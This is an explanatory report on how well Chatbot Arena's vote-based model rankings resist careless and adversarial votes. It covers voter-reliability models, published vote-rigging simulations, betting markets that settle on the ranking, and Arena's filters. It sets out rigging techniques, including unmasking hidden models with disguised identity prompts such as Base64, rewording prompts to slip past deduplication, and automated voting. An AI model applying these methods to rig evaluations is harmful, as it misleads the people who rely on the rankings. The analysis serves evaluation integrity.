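Simulations in another field also suggest that rankings tolerate random judgements well. Schools sometimes grade essays by asking judges which of two is better and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated such comparisons and found that replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking when the judgements were already moderately noisy. They also propose mixing coin tosses with human judgements to save money. However, their result concerns the order of a whole set of items, and a ranking can be broadly right while its top two places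 are wrong.

### Careless voters who share a habit

The calculation changes completely if careless voters all follow the same surface cue. Suppose model B is truly 50 points better than model A, but A always writes the longer answer. Four-fifths of voters read carefully, and the table shows three ways in which the remaining fifth might vote:

| What the remaining fifth do | B's share of wins | Apparent leader |
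|---|---|---|
| Read carefully too | 57.1% | B by 50 points |
| Flip a coin | 55.7% | B by 40 points |
| Choose the longer answer | 45.7% | A by 30 points |

Coin-flippers hide a fifth of B's lead. The same number of people choosing by length put the worse model first.

Random votes tend to cancel out as they accumulate, but votes for the longer answer all go to A. B would still come out ahead by luck nearly one time in five after 100 battles, but almost never after 10,000.

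Style control can remove much of this error, but it doesn't adjust for a shared preference for a confident tone or exact-looking figures. The share of careless votes therefore matters less than whether careless voters share a bias. A ranking could be better when 30% of voters choose at random than when 10% are swayed by the same superficial feature.

### Why disagreement doesn't identify careless voters

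Looking for people whose judgements differ from everyone else's is a way to find random voters only if careful voters agree with one another. Zhao and colleagues ran a small study to see whether they do.

The researchers recruited four computer science undergraduates who were keen on language technology and willing to judge answers thoughtfully. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They compared four models' answers to broad questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" They judged thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately, which should have made agreement easier than a single overall verdict would have.

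Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for groups of raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The study produced 20 values, one for each of five qualities in each of four pairs of models. The highest was 0.27, for reasoning in answers from a small and a large version of Llama 3. The average was about 0.06, and five values were below zero. Even when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o, the students agreed no more than chance on which answer had the better thesis.

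If the students had chosen each of two options equally often, any two of them would have agreed about 64% of the time at a kappa of 0.27. At the average kappa of 0.06, they would have agreed about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. A filter that removed people for disagreeing could not easily have distinguished these students from people who hadn't read the answers.

Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which thoughtful people were likely to differ, so the result shouldn't be applied to every battle. On BigCodeArena, where judges could run the programs, the two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.67. Disagreement is a better sign of random or dishonest votes when an answer can be shown to be wrong. But somebody who wants to hide such votes can ask open-ended questions.

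Comparing voters directly is even harder on Arena, because users write their own prompts and two people rarely judge the same pair of answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing voters' overall preferences among models instead, since people who differ on single answers tend to agree more about which systems are better. They also suggest asking voters for a written reason, which might discourage some from clicking without reading. Comparing overall preferences requires many votes from each person, and asking for reasons would make every vote take longer.

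### Two votes that changed the leader

A much-quoted result seems to contradict the claim that rankings tolerate random votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the same public collection of 57,477 votes as Zhao and colleagues. It found that deleting two of those votes, about 0.003%, made the top two models swap places.

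Huang and colleagues found those two votes through a deliberate search. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and estimated how much removing each one would change the gap between the leaders. They then deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader in front and refitted the model to confirm that the order had changed.

The top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In the two deleted battles, the second-ranked version had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Such surprising losses affect the ranking most, and removing them moved that version into first place.

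Both votes may well have been careless. One user had asked how to build a Python package that others could install. GPT-4 gave full instructions with code, while Vicuna's answer was sketchy and broke off. The other user, a student, wanted ideas for challenging C++ programming projects to put on a CV. GPT-4 suggested projects suited to C++, while the winning answer offered more general ideas, such as chatbots and image recognition. When Huang and colleagues gave the answers to GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, it rated both pairs easy to tell apart and picked GPT-4's answer each time. The student might still have preferred a chatbot project.

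Finding two odd votes among 57,477 doesn't show how many others there are. The 0.003% measures how fragile the lead was, and a lead can be fragile however carefully people vote. Huang and colleagues applied the same method to 109,892 NBA games and found that deleting 17 of them, about 0.016%, swapped the top two teams. Basketball results don't depend on votes, so careless voting can't explain that swap. The top two teams were close, as the two versions of GPT-4 were.

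When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from the Arena data, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the second to fifth models, they had to delete 63. The same people had cast the remaining votes, so the greater stability came from the wider gap between the leader and its nearest rival.

Removing two chosen votes could change which model ranked first, but removing votes at random had much less effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, or about 575, in each of 100 trials, and the same model stayed on top in 77 of them. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed on top in 97% of trials.

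Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found a similar contrast when they both deleted and reversed votes. Three well-chosen reversals changed the top model in the same Arena data, whereas up to 30 random changes barely affected the overall order.

Careless voters don't choose which battles to spoil, so the random trials are a better guide to the harm they do. The chosen votes are more relevant to deliberate manipulation of the ranking.

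Huang and colleagues also tested MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, with mostly graduate students judging the answers. They had to delete 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change which model ranked first. They suggest that expert judges and better questions made the ranking harder to change. That may be right, but MT-Bench compared only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would have had the same effect.

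### Estimating how reliable each voter is

Instead of deciding which votes to throw out, a site could estimate each voter's reliability and give the votes of unreliable people less weight. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a method of this kind, called Crowd-BT, ten years before Arena existed. It gives every voter a reliability, written η (eta), which is the probability that the voter agrees with the true preference:

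P(voter chooses A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

For a perfectly reliable voter, η is 1 and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. For someone who flips a coin, η is 0.5 and the probability is one half whatever the scores are, so that person's votes have no influence on the scores. An η near 0 describes someone who consistently picks the worse item, and the method counts those votes in reverse. Someone who reads carefully four times out of five and otherwise flips a coin has an η of 0.9.

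Nobody knows the reliabilities in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the scores. It first fits the scores as if every voter were reliable. It then lowers the reliability of people whose votes fit those scores badly and refits the scores with the new weights. It repeats these two steps until the scores and reliabilities barely change.

Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which 100 annotators made 40 comparisons each. The table shows how many pairs of items ended up in the right order:

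| Average reliability of annotators | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT with five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

The method helped most when the annotators were a mix of good and bad. When most were bad, it relied on the wrong ones and did worse than the ordinary formula, unless it could first check the annotators on five comparisons with known answers.

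The gain was smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues paid 624 annotators to judge which of two documents was harder to read, using 491 documents whose reading level was already known. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. These annotators were already fairly good, and Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, applied a similar idea to Arena's own votes. Their formula multiplies the gap between two scores by the voter's ability, θ (theta):

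P(voter chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (score A − score B)))

A voter with a high θ nearly always picks the higher-rated model. A voter with a θ of zero is equally likely to pick either one, and a voter with a negative θ tends to pick the lower-rated model. Liu and colleagues found that including this measure of ability improved predictions of how people voted only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.758 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

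They also altered some users' votes to see whether the method would catch them, and reported up to 95% accuracy on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. That figure probably overstates how well the method would detect careless people. In the test labeled "random", a vote for A always became either a tie or a vote for B. Someone actually flipping a coin would match the original vote about half the time and would be harder to spot.

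*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) describes a third method, which uses the same coin-flip formula as the calculation above but with a separate r for each person. The researchers resampled the raters many times and checked how often each method put the right item first. For judgements of compressed images by people who had not passed a screening test, the new method did so 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a standard version of Bradley-Terry. In a set of over 100,000 chatbot comparisons, the improvement was smaller, from 97.4% to 98.5%. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation.

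### Too few votes per person

All three methods need a reasonable number of votes from each person, and most Arena voters don't cast enough. Liu and colleagues started with 33,000 votes from 13,000 internet addresses, or about 2.5 votes per address. They dropped everyone with fewer than 50 votes because the estimates would have been unstable. That left 42 people and 4,321 votes, so the method couldn't be applied to 87% of the votes. The 42 may also have been unusual, since someone who votes 50 times is probably more interested in comparing models than someone who votes twice.

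Two votes are too few to tell whether a voter is careful. Suppose 80% of voters are careful and 20% flip coins, and somebody votes in two battles where one model has a 100-point lead. A careful voter chooses the weaker model 36% of the time and a coin-flipper 50% of the time. If this person chose the weaker model in both battles, the probability that they are careful falls from 80% to about 67%. Even with this worst possible record, they are still about twice as likely to be careful as to be flipping coins.

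After 50 such battles, a careful voter would have picked the stronger model about 32 times, and someone voting at random about 25 times. Chance can easily shift either count by seven, so 50 votes are only just enough to tell the two voters apart. If the models were 20 points apart, as many leading models are, telling the voters apart would take more than a thousand votes.

Aczel and colleagues also found in their tests that, with few comparisons per person, their method did about as well as one that treated everybody as equally reliable. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* points out that the Arena votes it used don't show who cast them, so outsiders can't try such a method on that data. Arena can link votes from the same internet address, as it does when looking for abnormal voters, but a person who voted twice still has only two votes on record.

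Even with more votes per person, the methods would still measure agreement with the crowd. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their ability score mainly reflects how well a voter tells models apart and how consistent that voter is with others. If most voters prefer long, confident answers, people who share that preference will look reliable, and a voter who regularly picks the short, correct answer will lose influence.

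Comparisons with known answers would avoid this problem, because the site could judge voters against those answers. Chen and colleagues used five such comparisons to make their method work when most annotators were bad. But in the early data, most Arena voters cast fewer than five votes in all.

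## Votes cast by people or programs that know the model

Arena hides the models' names so that no voter, whether or not they read the answers, knows which model their vote helps. Someone who admires Anthropic or distrusts Google then has only the two answers to go on. This fails if the conversation contains an identity leak, meaning anything that reveals which model or company wrote an answer.

### How voters find out

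Many leaks of a model's identity are innocent, as when a curious user asks a model its name. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that models usually answer with the name of their family, such as Llama, and not the exact version. The family name can be enough to sway a voter who has feelings about the company. Arena discards votes from conversations of this kind. People who use one chatbot every day also get to know how it writes, and Arena can't easily discard their votes because nothing in the conversation records that they recognized the model.

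In *Are LMARENA.ai Scores Skewed by Industry Insiders?* (2025), Samuel Müller, a doctoral student in machine learning, describes a game in which he tried to match answers to three well-known models. He got 17 of 20 rounds right when he could see two answers from each model, and 13 of 20 when he could see only one. Guessing would have gotten about three right. The test involved one person and three models, while an Arena voter may face any of several hundred models. However, a biased voter only needs to recognize a favorite.

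Müller worried mainly about the staff of AI companies. He calculated that if half of OpenAI's roughly 2,000 employees had voted once a day for a year, they would have cast more than a tenth of the 2.7 million votes Arena had received by then. He had no evidence that they voted nearly that often. Many of their battles would also have involved no OpenAI model, so they could not have voted for their own company's models in those battles.

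He also suggests that employees would prefer their own models because they designed them to their own taste. In that case the vote might be sincere, since they would have chosen the same answer without recognizing the model. The vote is biased only if knowing the source changed the choice, and the voting record doesn't show whether it did.

A small share of loyal voters can matter at the top of the ranking. Suppose two equally good models are compared, 2% of voters recognize one of them and always choose it, and everyone else splits evenly. The favored model wins 51% of the battles, which gives it a 7-point lead, the same as the gap between first and second place in Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026. If the other model has as many loyal voters, the effects cancel out, so a company gains only if it has more fans than its rival or its fans recognize its models more often.

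### Fans, bettors and programs

A fan who recognizes a favorite model and votes for it regardless of the answers is casting an adversarial vote, even if the fan does so only a few times a month and doesn't think of it as cheating.

People who are paid to vote or have bet on the ranking have a reason to vote hundreds of times and to vote against answers that are plainly better. A bettor needs the ranking to be wrong only when the bet settles. A company that wanted to advertise a high score would need the distortion to last longer, but it would recognize its own models more easily than an outsider would.

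A program could cast far more votes than a person could by hand. A fan, a bettor or a company could use one, so evidence that a program cast some votes doesn't show who wanted them or why.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers, several of whom are co-authors, and estimated how many adversarial votes it would take to change a model's rank. They added simulated votes to Arena's historical record, which did not affect the real ranking. They assumed that the attacker recognized the target model 95% of the time, voted only when it seemed to be present, and faced no defenses.

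For the five leading models at the time, moving one place took this many votes:

| Starting rank | Votes the model already had | To move up one place | To move down one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,514 | – | 557 |
| 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 454 |
| 3 | 77,509 | 903 | 3,125 |
| 4 | 19,307 | 1,236 | 163 |
| 5 | 47,703 | 322 | – |

Six of these eight moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. The other two contradict the paper's claim that moving a model one place always takes fewer than 1,000. The model in third place was the hardest to push down, partly because it already had so many votes. The gap to the next model also matters, which is probably why 163 votes were enough to swap fourth and fifth place. Larger jumps took more votes, with 3,127 needed to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first.

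Models near the bottom of the leaderboard had between about 2,400 and 5,000 votes each, and on average they needed about 30% as many adversarial votes as the leaders to move a few places. One rose from 129th to 125th with 381 adversarial votes. Few people would bother to manipulate a rank that low, but a strong new model can be just as easy to manipulate, because Arena may list it after as few as 1,000 votes.

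An attacker has to enter far more prompts than the vote counts show, because Arena chooses the models and the right one appears only occasionally. Moving the leader to second place took 557 votes but about 35,000 prompts, or roughly 63 per useful vote. At a minute each, that is nearly 600 hours of work. A single bettor voting by hand could not finish in a month and would have to hire many people or use a program.

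*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more worrying estimate, that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank, even counting every battle the attacker took part in. The simulated attacker also voted in battles between two other models. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a defeat for a close rival can help a model that wasn't in the battle. The attacker therefore wastes far fewer prompts, but has to recognize many models instead of one.

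In one simulation, about 27,000 additional ordinary votes raised a small model called Phi-3 by one place, while votes directed at improving its rank raised it by 15.

### Why direction matters more than number

Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison with the 55,000 votes they had used for their random-label test. This time the altered votes all favored the model in question:

| Model | Original rank | 10% random votes | 10% adversarial votes |
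|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |

The random votes moved the models in different directions, while the adversarial ones moved all three up. (Zhao and colleagues describe Llama-2-13B's move from 39th to 28th as nine places, so one of their figures must be wrong.) The 10% is again an assumption, though they argue that an attacker could reach such a share with a newly released model, because Arena shows new models more often. With 1% adversarial votes the results were less consistent, and Llama-2-7B fell two places.

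A short calculation shows why direction makes such a difference. Take a model that has won exactly half of its battles against equally rated opponents, and hold the opponents' scores fixed. Extra votes would typically change its score like this:

| Extra votes | Model with 1,000 battles | Model with 20,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 coin flips | 3 points up or down | 0.2 points up or down |
| 100 votes for the model | 32 points up | 2 points up |
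| 500 votes for the model | 120 points up | 8 points up |

For the model with 1,000 battles, random votes would typically move the score by no more than about 5 or 6 points, however many are added. A few hundred directed votes can move it further.

Careless voters who always choose the longer answer also bias the results in one direction, but Arena can estimate that effect from the answers. An adversarial voter can favor one model whatever its answers look like, so style control can't measure the effect of those votes.

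### Automated votes on the live site

On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to enter 100 prompts on Arena and vote on the answers. The site accepted the votes, which a simulation could not have shown. The researchers made every vote a tie to avoid helping any model.

This was good evidence that a program could get past Arena's initial checks, at least on a small scale. A hundred ties are much less conspicuous than thousands of votes for one model. Arena also removes suspicious votes afterward, and the researchers could not see whether it had removed theirs, so the votes may not have counted.

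About a fifth of the answers in the test happened to come from two models in the Yi-Lightning family, which their developer released two days later. Zhao and colleagues assume that Arena had early access and was showing them more often to collect enough votes. A model in that position has few votes and appears often, so adversarial votes would affect its ranking more than at any later time.

In January 2025, Arena said in a note in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". This statement deserves some weight, because both teams of simulation researchers had warned Arena of the danger in August and September 2024, and its developers, unlike outsiders, could search the full voting records. But the statement would also be true if Arena had failed to notice an attack. The 100 ties don't contradict it,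 since the researchers weren't trying to change the ranking.

### Bets that pay out on the ranking

By then people outside the AI industry had a financial reason to care which model ranked first. Mousterou (2025) pointed out in a post that Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, was using Arena's ranking to settle a bet on which AI model would be on top at the end of January.

These bets have since grown into a sizable business. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), trading in Polymarket's monthly contract peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. It totaled about $202 million over the fifteen months from August 2025, compared with about $12 million on Kalshi, a rival exchange.

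Those totals overstate what a cheat could win, because traders can resell the same contract many times and each sale adds to the volume. Most bettors also trade modest amounts. Struct's page on the June 2026 contract, *which company has best ai model end of june*, at one point showed $5 million in trading by 7,380 people, an average of less than $700 each. Only someone with a much larger stake would have reason to pay for tens of thousands of prompts.

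The bets' settlement rules would suit such a person. Polymarket checks the ranking once, at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month, and pays out on the company in first place. Kalshi checks two hours earlier and pays out on a named model. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, later revisions to the ranking make no difference. If Arena found and removed false votes the next morning, the bets would still stand.

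Both exchanges also settle bets using the ranking without style control, in which long, heavily formatted answers keep their full advantage.

Something similar may have happened to Spotify. Castle's *will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026) describes how a song by Malcolm Todd suddenly reached the top of Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026. Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams that it considered artificial and moved the song down to fourth. The prediction market Kalshi had already paid people who bet that the song would reach number one, which traders had earlier given about a 2.5% chance. Nobody has shown that bettors were responsible for the streams.

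Castle sells bot-detection software, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but it reports no case on Arena. Apparently, no confirmed case of people rigging Arena's votes to win a bet has become public.

Bettors also have easier ways to make money than casting votes. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, interviewed Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025 without casting any votes. McCoy had noticed that other people were misreading a ranking site in favor of OpenAI's new GPT-5, so he put $4,500 on Google's Gemini and sold when the price rose.

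The exchanges' rules are clearer about inside information than about voting. In Solflare's market *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*, employees of the organization that supplies the result may not trade, and neither may anyone with important private information about it. It is unclear whether a bettor's plan to cast hundreds of votes counts as private information.

### The claim on Reddit

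After Arena's January 2025 statement, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to have rigged votes to win bets on the ranking. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000, and one said it came from two markets. The poster also said that others must be doing the same, "especially companies like Google". A commenter using the name of Google's Logan Kilpatrick replied that Google did not.

Arena denied that the method would have worked. It said a simple script would not get past its defenses, an attacker might not notice when the site filtered out their votes, and it would release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. The post then disappeared. A commenter said Arena had requested this and complained that even a mistaken claim deserved discussion.

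Another commenter found the denial unconvincing because Arena never said it had found and blocked those particular votes, even though the poster had apparently given enough detail to look for them. Arena only described defenses that ought to have stopped them. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove that the votes got through. Arena may have said little because telling attackers which votes it caught would help them avoid being caught again.

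The poster's winnings, even if they were real, wouldn't prove that the poster influenced the results. Someone who makes two bets at even odds will win both a quarter of the time by chance, and more often by backing favorites. People who bet and lose are also less likely to post about it.

To check the story, an outsider would have to compare the poster's betting records and a timestamped list of the votes with the votes that Arena counted. The poster stayed anonymous, and Arena did not publish its records for comparison. The promised test would have shown how well the defenses worked against a known attack, but not whether they had stopped this one.

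## How Arena filters votes and looks for abnormal voters

Arena has described its defenses against bad votes in a research paper, policy pages and a public changelog. Most of these defenses target bots, repeated prompts and people who know which model they are judging. Voting after only a glance at the two answers breaks no rule. Only one defense, a statistical test for abnormal voters, is meant to remove votes because they don't reflect the answers' quality.

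| Date | Measure | Votes it removes or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Counting only votes cast while names are hidden | Votes by people who can see the names |
| By early 2024 | Keyword filter | Votes on conversations that mention a model or company |
| By August 2024 | Bot protection, vote limits, test for abnormal users | Automated, excessive or odd voting |
| By May 2025 | Google reCAPTCHA, cap on the top 0.1% of prompts | Automated votes, votes on very common prompts |
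| July 2025 | AI classifier for identity leaks, cap widened to the top 0.5% | Attempts to unmask a model, more repeated prompts |
| September 2025 | New filter for abnormal voting patterns | All votes by the users it flags |
| January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters | Bad votes that earlier processing had let through |

### Hidden names and identity leaks

Arena's oldest rule is to count only votes that people cast before seeing the models' names. Chiang and colleagues applied it in a ranking they published about a week after the site launched.

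That rule doesn't help if the conversation itself reveals a model's name. The Berkeley researchers therefore dropped any conversation that contained keywords such as GPT, Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic. This filter also throws out the vote of someone who innocently asks for a history of OpenAI, and it misses disguised names. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that a user could, for example, ask a model to give its name in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

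In July 2025 Arena described an AI classifier that labels a conversation as a leak if the user's prompts try to extract the model's identity. Arena then removes that conversation and any associated with it. Fewer than 4% of votes get the label. Such a classifier should keep conversations about the history of OpenAI, and it should catch the Base64 trick because the request itself is suspicious. It is less clear what happens when a model mentions its maker without being asked, or whether the keyword filter still runs. Neither filter can catch a voter who recognizes a model by its style.

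### Bot checks, vote limits and logins

The fullest list of defenses is in a policy that LMArena published on 27 May 2025. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from automated traffic, screens all visitors. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which works in the background and estimates how likely a visitor is to be a program, checks every chat and every vote. LMArena also delays each release of the ranking so that staff can deal with problems by hand. The delay is particularly useful against people who bet on the ranking.

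The site's developers were still adding reCAPTCHA in January 2025, so the 100 automated votes that Zhao and colleagues cast in October 2024 probably didn't go through all of these checks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a program could do now.

The May 2025 policy also limits how many votes can come from one internet address in a day, but doesn't give the number. In its current FAQ, Arena invites people to vote as often as they like. Either the limit is too high for most visitors to notice or Arena has dropped it.

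A limit on votes hinders an attacker much less than a limit on prompts would. In the simulations described in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, pushing the leading model down to second place took 35,000 prompts but only 557 votes. With a limit of 20 votes a day, a single address could cast all 557 in four weeks, whereas with a limit of 20 prompts a day it would need nearly five years. Finishing within a month under the prompt limit would take about 60 addresses. But a strict limit on prompts would also affect honest people who share an address, as people in an office or university often do. Most careless voters don't vote often enough to reach either limit.

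LMArena said in the same policy that it planned to add optional logins, and by October 2025 its *Privacy Policy* referred to people logging in through Google. An attacker can decline an optional login. Logins could still help the site judge honest users, because they can link one person's votes across several devices, and the methods for estimating a voter's reliability need far more votes per person than most internet addresses supply.

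### Repeated prompts

Thousands of people enter the same few prompts into Arena. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that 2.1% of the prompts were some version of "hi". Others were well-known trick questions that people like to try on each new model, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". About 75% of each day's prompts, though, were unlike any from an earlier day.

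Many repeated prompts came from the same person asking the same question again. When Arena removed repeats by the same user on the same day, the share of unique prompts rose from 65% to 80%, so these repeats made up about 19% of all prompts. (Elsewhere the post says that 65% of prompts had appeared before, which is apparently a slip.) Arena welcomes these repeats because one person then judges several pairs of models on the same question. After a few rounds, that person may also know what a good answer looks like.

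Arena uses deduplication to stop popular prompts from having too much influence. It turns each prompt into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same, and counts how often each one appears. For each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, Arena keeps a limited number of conversations and discards the rest, but it doesn't say what the limit is. This removes around 10% of all votes, more than twice as many as the filter for identity leaks.

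Removing votes on "hi" probably improves the ranking, because two greetings give a voter almost nothing to compare. The case for removing votes on "strawberry" is weaker. The question has one right answer, which anyone can check by counting the letters, so these votes may be among the most reliable on the site. Too many of them would still distort the ranking, because they test one narrow skill.

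The filter also hinders attackers who have learned how their target model answers one prompt and keep reusing it. But changing even a comma normally changes a prompt's hash, so an attacker may be able to get around the filter by varying the wording.

Deduplication seems to have little effect on scores. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) looked at 7,327 prompts from battles between Meta's Llama 3 and other leading models. About 9% were duplicates, and removing them didn't significantly change how often Llama 3 won. Arena published no comparison of scores before and after it strengthened the filter in July 2025. In January 2026 it extended deduplication to its image and video rankings and applied its other filters more consistently. It reported that these changes together made little difference to the rankings, though scores based on few votes could move more.

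The filter should have only a small effect. If the 10% of votes that Arena removes were all coin flips and everyone else voted carefully, a true lead of 20 points would look like 18 points before the filter and 20 after it. If the removed votes were no worse than the others, removing them would leave the leads about the same and increase the margins of error by about 5%.

The Llama 3 post, now on Arena's site, also describes a way to limit the influence of people who vote very often. The researchers calculated the model's win rate among each person's votes, then averaged those rates. Suppose one fan votes for a model 50 times out of 50, while ten other people vote once each and split evenly. The model wins 55 of the 60 votes, or 92%, but the average of the eleven people's win rates is only 55%. However, this method gives someone who clicked once without reading as much weight as someone who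 judged 50 battles carefully. The main ranking gives less weight to pairs of models that are compared often, but apparently not to people who vote often.

### What Arena discloses about its filters

In a policy last updated on 31 May 2024, LMSYS (2024) promised to publish its whole evaluation process, including how it identified anomalous users, so that others could reproduce it. A year later, LMArena's policy listed seven safeguards, from bot checks to the delayed release. Arena's version dated 30 April 2026 had no such list. The policy online in October 2026 doesn't have one either, and refers readers to the changelog and to Arena-Rank, the company's published ranking code.

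Arena still filters votes. It wrote in its January 2026 changelog that it now applies its filters for identity leaks and data quality more consistently across all votes, which implies that some earlier rankings included votes the filters should have removed. Arena may have shortened the policy to avoid helping attackers, but outsiders can no longer tell from it whether the daily limit or the checks on every vote are still in place.

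LMArena describes Arena-Rank as the code behind all its rankings. The features it highlights are weighting battles, calculating margins of error and running faster, all of which apply after the votes have been filtered. Someone who runs the code on Arena's published votes can check whether they produce the scores, but not whether Arena removed the right votes beforehand.

According to its changelog, Arena added a filter on 17 September 2025 that removes the votes of users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". Arena said it wanted to exclude people whose votes didn't depend on the quality of the answers, but it didn't say how the filter works or how many votes it removes.

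The date is puzzling because the May 2025 policy had already claimed that the site effectively identified malicious users with the original paper's test. The new filter may have replaced that test, or Arena may previously have used the test only to watch for suspicious users, without removing their votes from the ranking.

### The published test for abnormal users

The only method Arena has explained in detail is the one Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 as "a first step" toward finding abnormal internet addresses. It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. For every vote it calculates a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the vote is unusual:

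p = (1 + past votes at least as favorable to the second model) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

The "second model" is the one listed second in the data, regardless of its place on the screen. Suppose 100 people have judged a pair and 10 chose the second model. If a new user also chooses it, p is 11/101, or about 0.11.

One unusual vote means little, so the test combines a user's votes by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised in the 1920s. After j votes it calculates:

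M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pⱼ)

A p-value of 1 adds nothing to M, and smaller p-values add more. If M passes a threshold, the test flags the user. The threshold rises with the number of votes and depends on alpha, the risk the researchers will accept of wrongly flagging an ordinary user.

With alpha at 0.1, the threshold after ten votes is 35.0. Ten votes with a p-value of 0.1 each give an M of 46.1, so the test flags the user. Ten votes with a p-value of 0.3 each give an M of 24.1, so it doesn't.

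The test is surprisingly lenient in the second result. A voter with ten p-values of 0.3 has sided with a 30% minority ten times in a row. Somebody who voted like the rest of the crowd would do that only about six times in a million. The test does not flag this voter because Fisher's method assumes that p-values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but a choice between two models allows only two values for each pair, and the larger one is always 1.

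The software checks M at only five points, chosen at random from a user's first 100 votes. The random choice prevents an attacker from behaving well just before a check. But someone who votes three times has only about a 14% chance of being checked, and users in the early data averaged fewer than three votes, so the software never tests most visitors.

### How well the test worked

Chiang and colleagues tried the method on 50 users. They picked 25 abnormal ones by hand, people whose prompts were highly repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. The other 25 were normal users with at least 50 votes each. The results with alpha at 0.1 were:

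| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal users | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The test caught 13 of the 25 abnormal users (52%) and cleared 24 of the 25 normal users (96%). The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, a term that normally means the share of abnormal users caught, but its figure appears to be the share of flags that were correct, 13 out of 14. Similarly, its true negative rate of 60% to 70% matches the share of unflagged users who were normal, 24 out of 36. The test was therefore better at clearing normal users and worse at catching abnormal ones than the paper's wording suggests.

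The share of correct flags would also be lower on the real site, where presumably far fewer than half of users are abnormal. If 50 of 1,000 frequent voters were abnormal and the test performed as it did here, it would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 38 of the 950 normal voters, so most of its flags would be wrong. The rates behind this estimate are rough because they come from samples of 25. The true share of normal users the test flags could be close to zero or as high as 20%.

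These abnormal users were also easy to recognize, since the researchers had found them by reading their prompts, but a careless voter may ask sensible questions and then ignore the answers. Even among the obvious cases, the test missed users who behaved abnormally only some of the time, as most careless voters probably do. Chiang and colleagues tried more rigorous versions of the test, but they caught too few people.

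### A problem with the printed formula

Under this formula, a vote for the first model also adds nothing to M, however strange the vote is, and the paper doesn't discuss this. The data records a vote for the second model as 1 and a vote for the first as 0. Every past vote is at least 0, so whenever a user chooses the first model, the formula counts all the past votes and p is exactly 1.

Suppose somebody votes for Granite, the small model from the November 2026 ranking, every time it meets Gemini 4 Carbon. Based on the scores, Granite has a 22% chance of winning each battle. M passes the threshold after about 20 votes if Granite is the second model in the data, but if Granite is the first, M stays at zero no matter how many votes they cast.

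The formula also almost never flags someone who flips a coin. To be flagged, a user needs an M of at least 2.4 per vote on average, even at the hundredth vote, and more before that. A coin-flipper would typically get this:

| Past votes for the second model | p for a vote for the first | p for a vote for the second | Average added to M per coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
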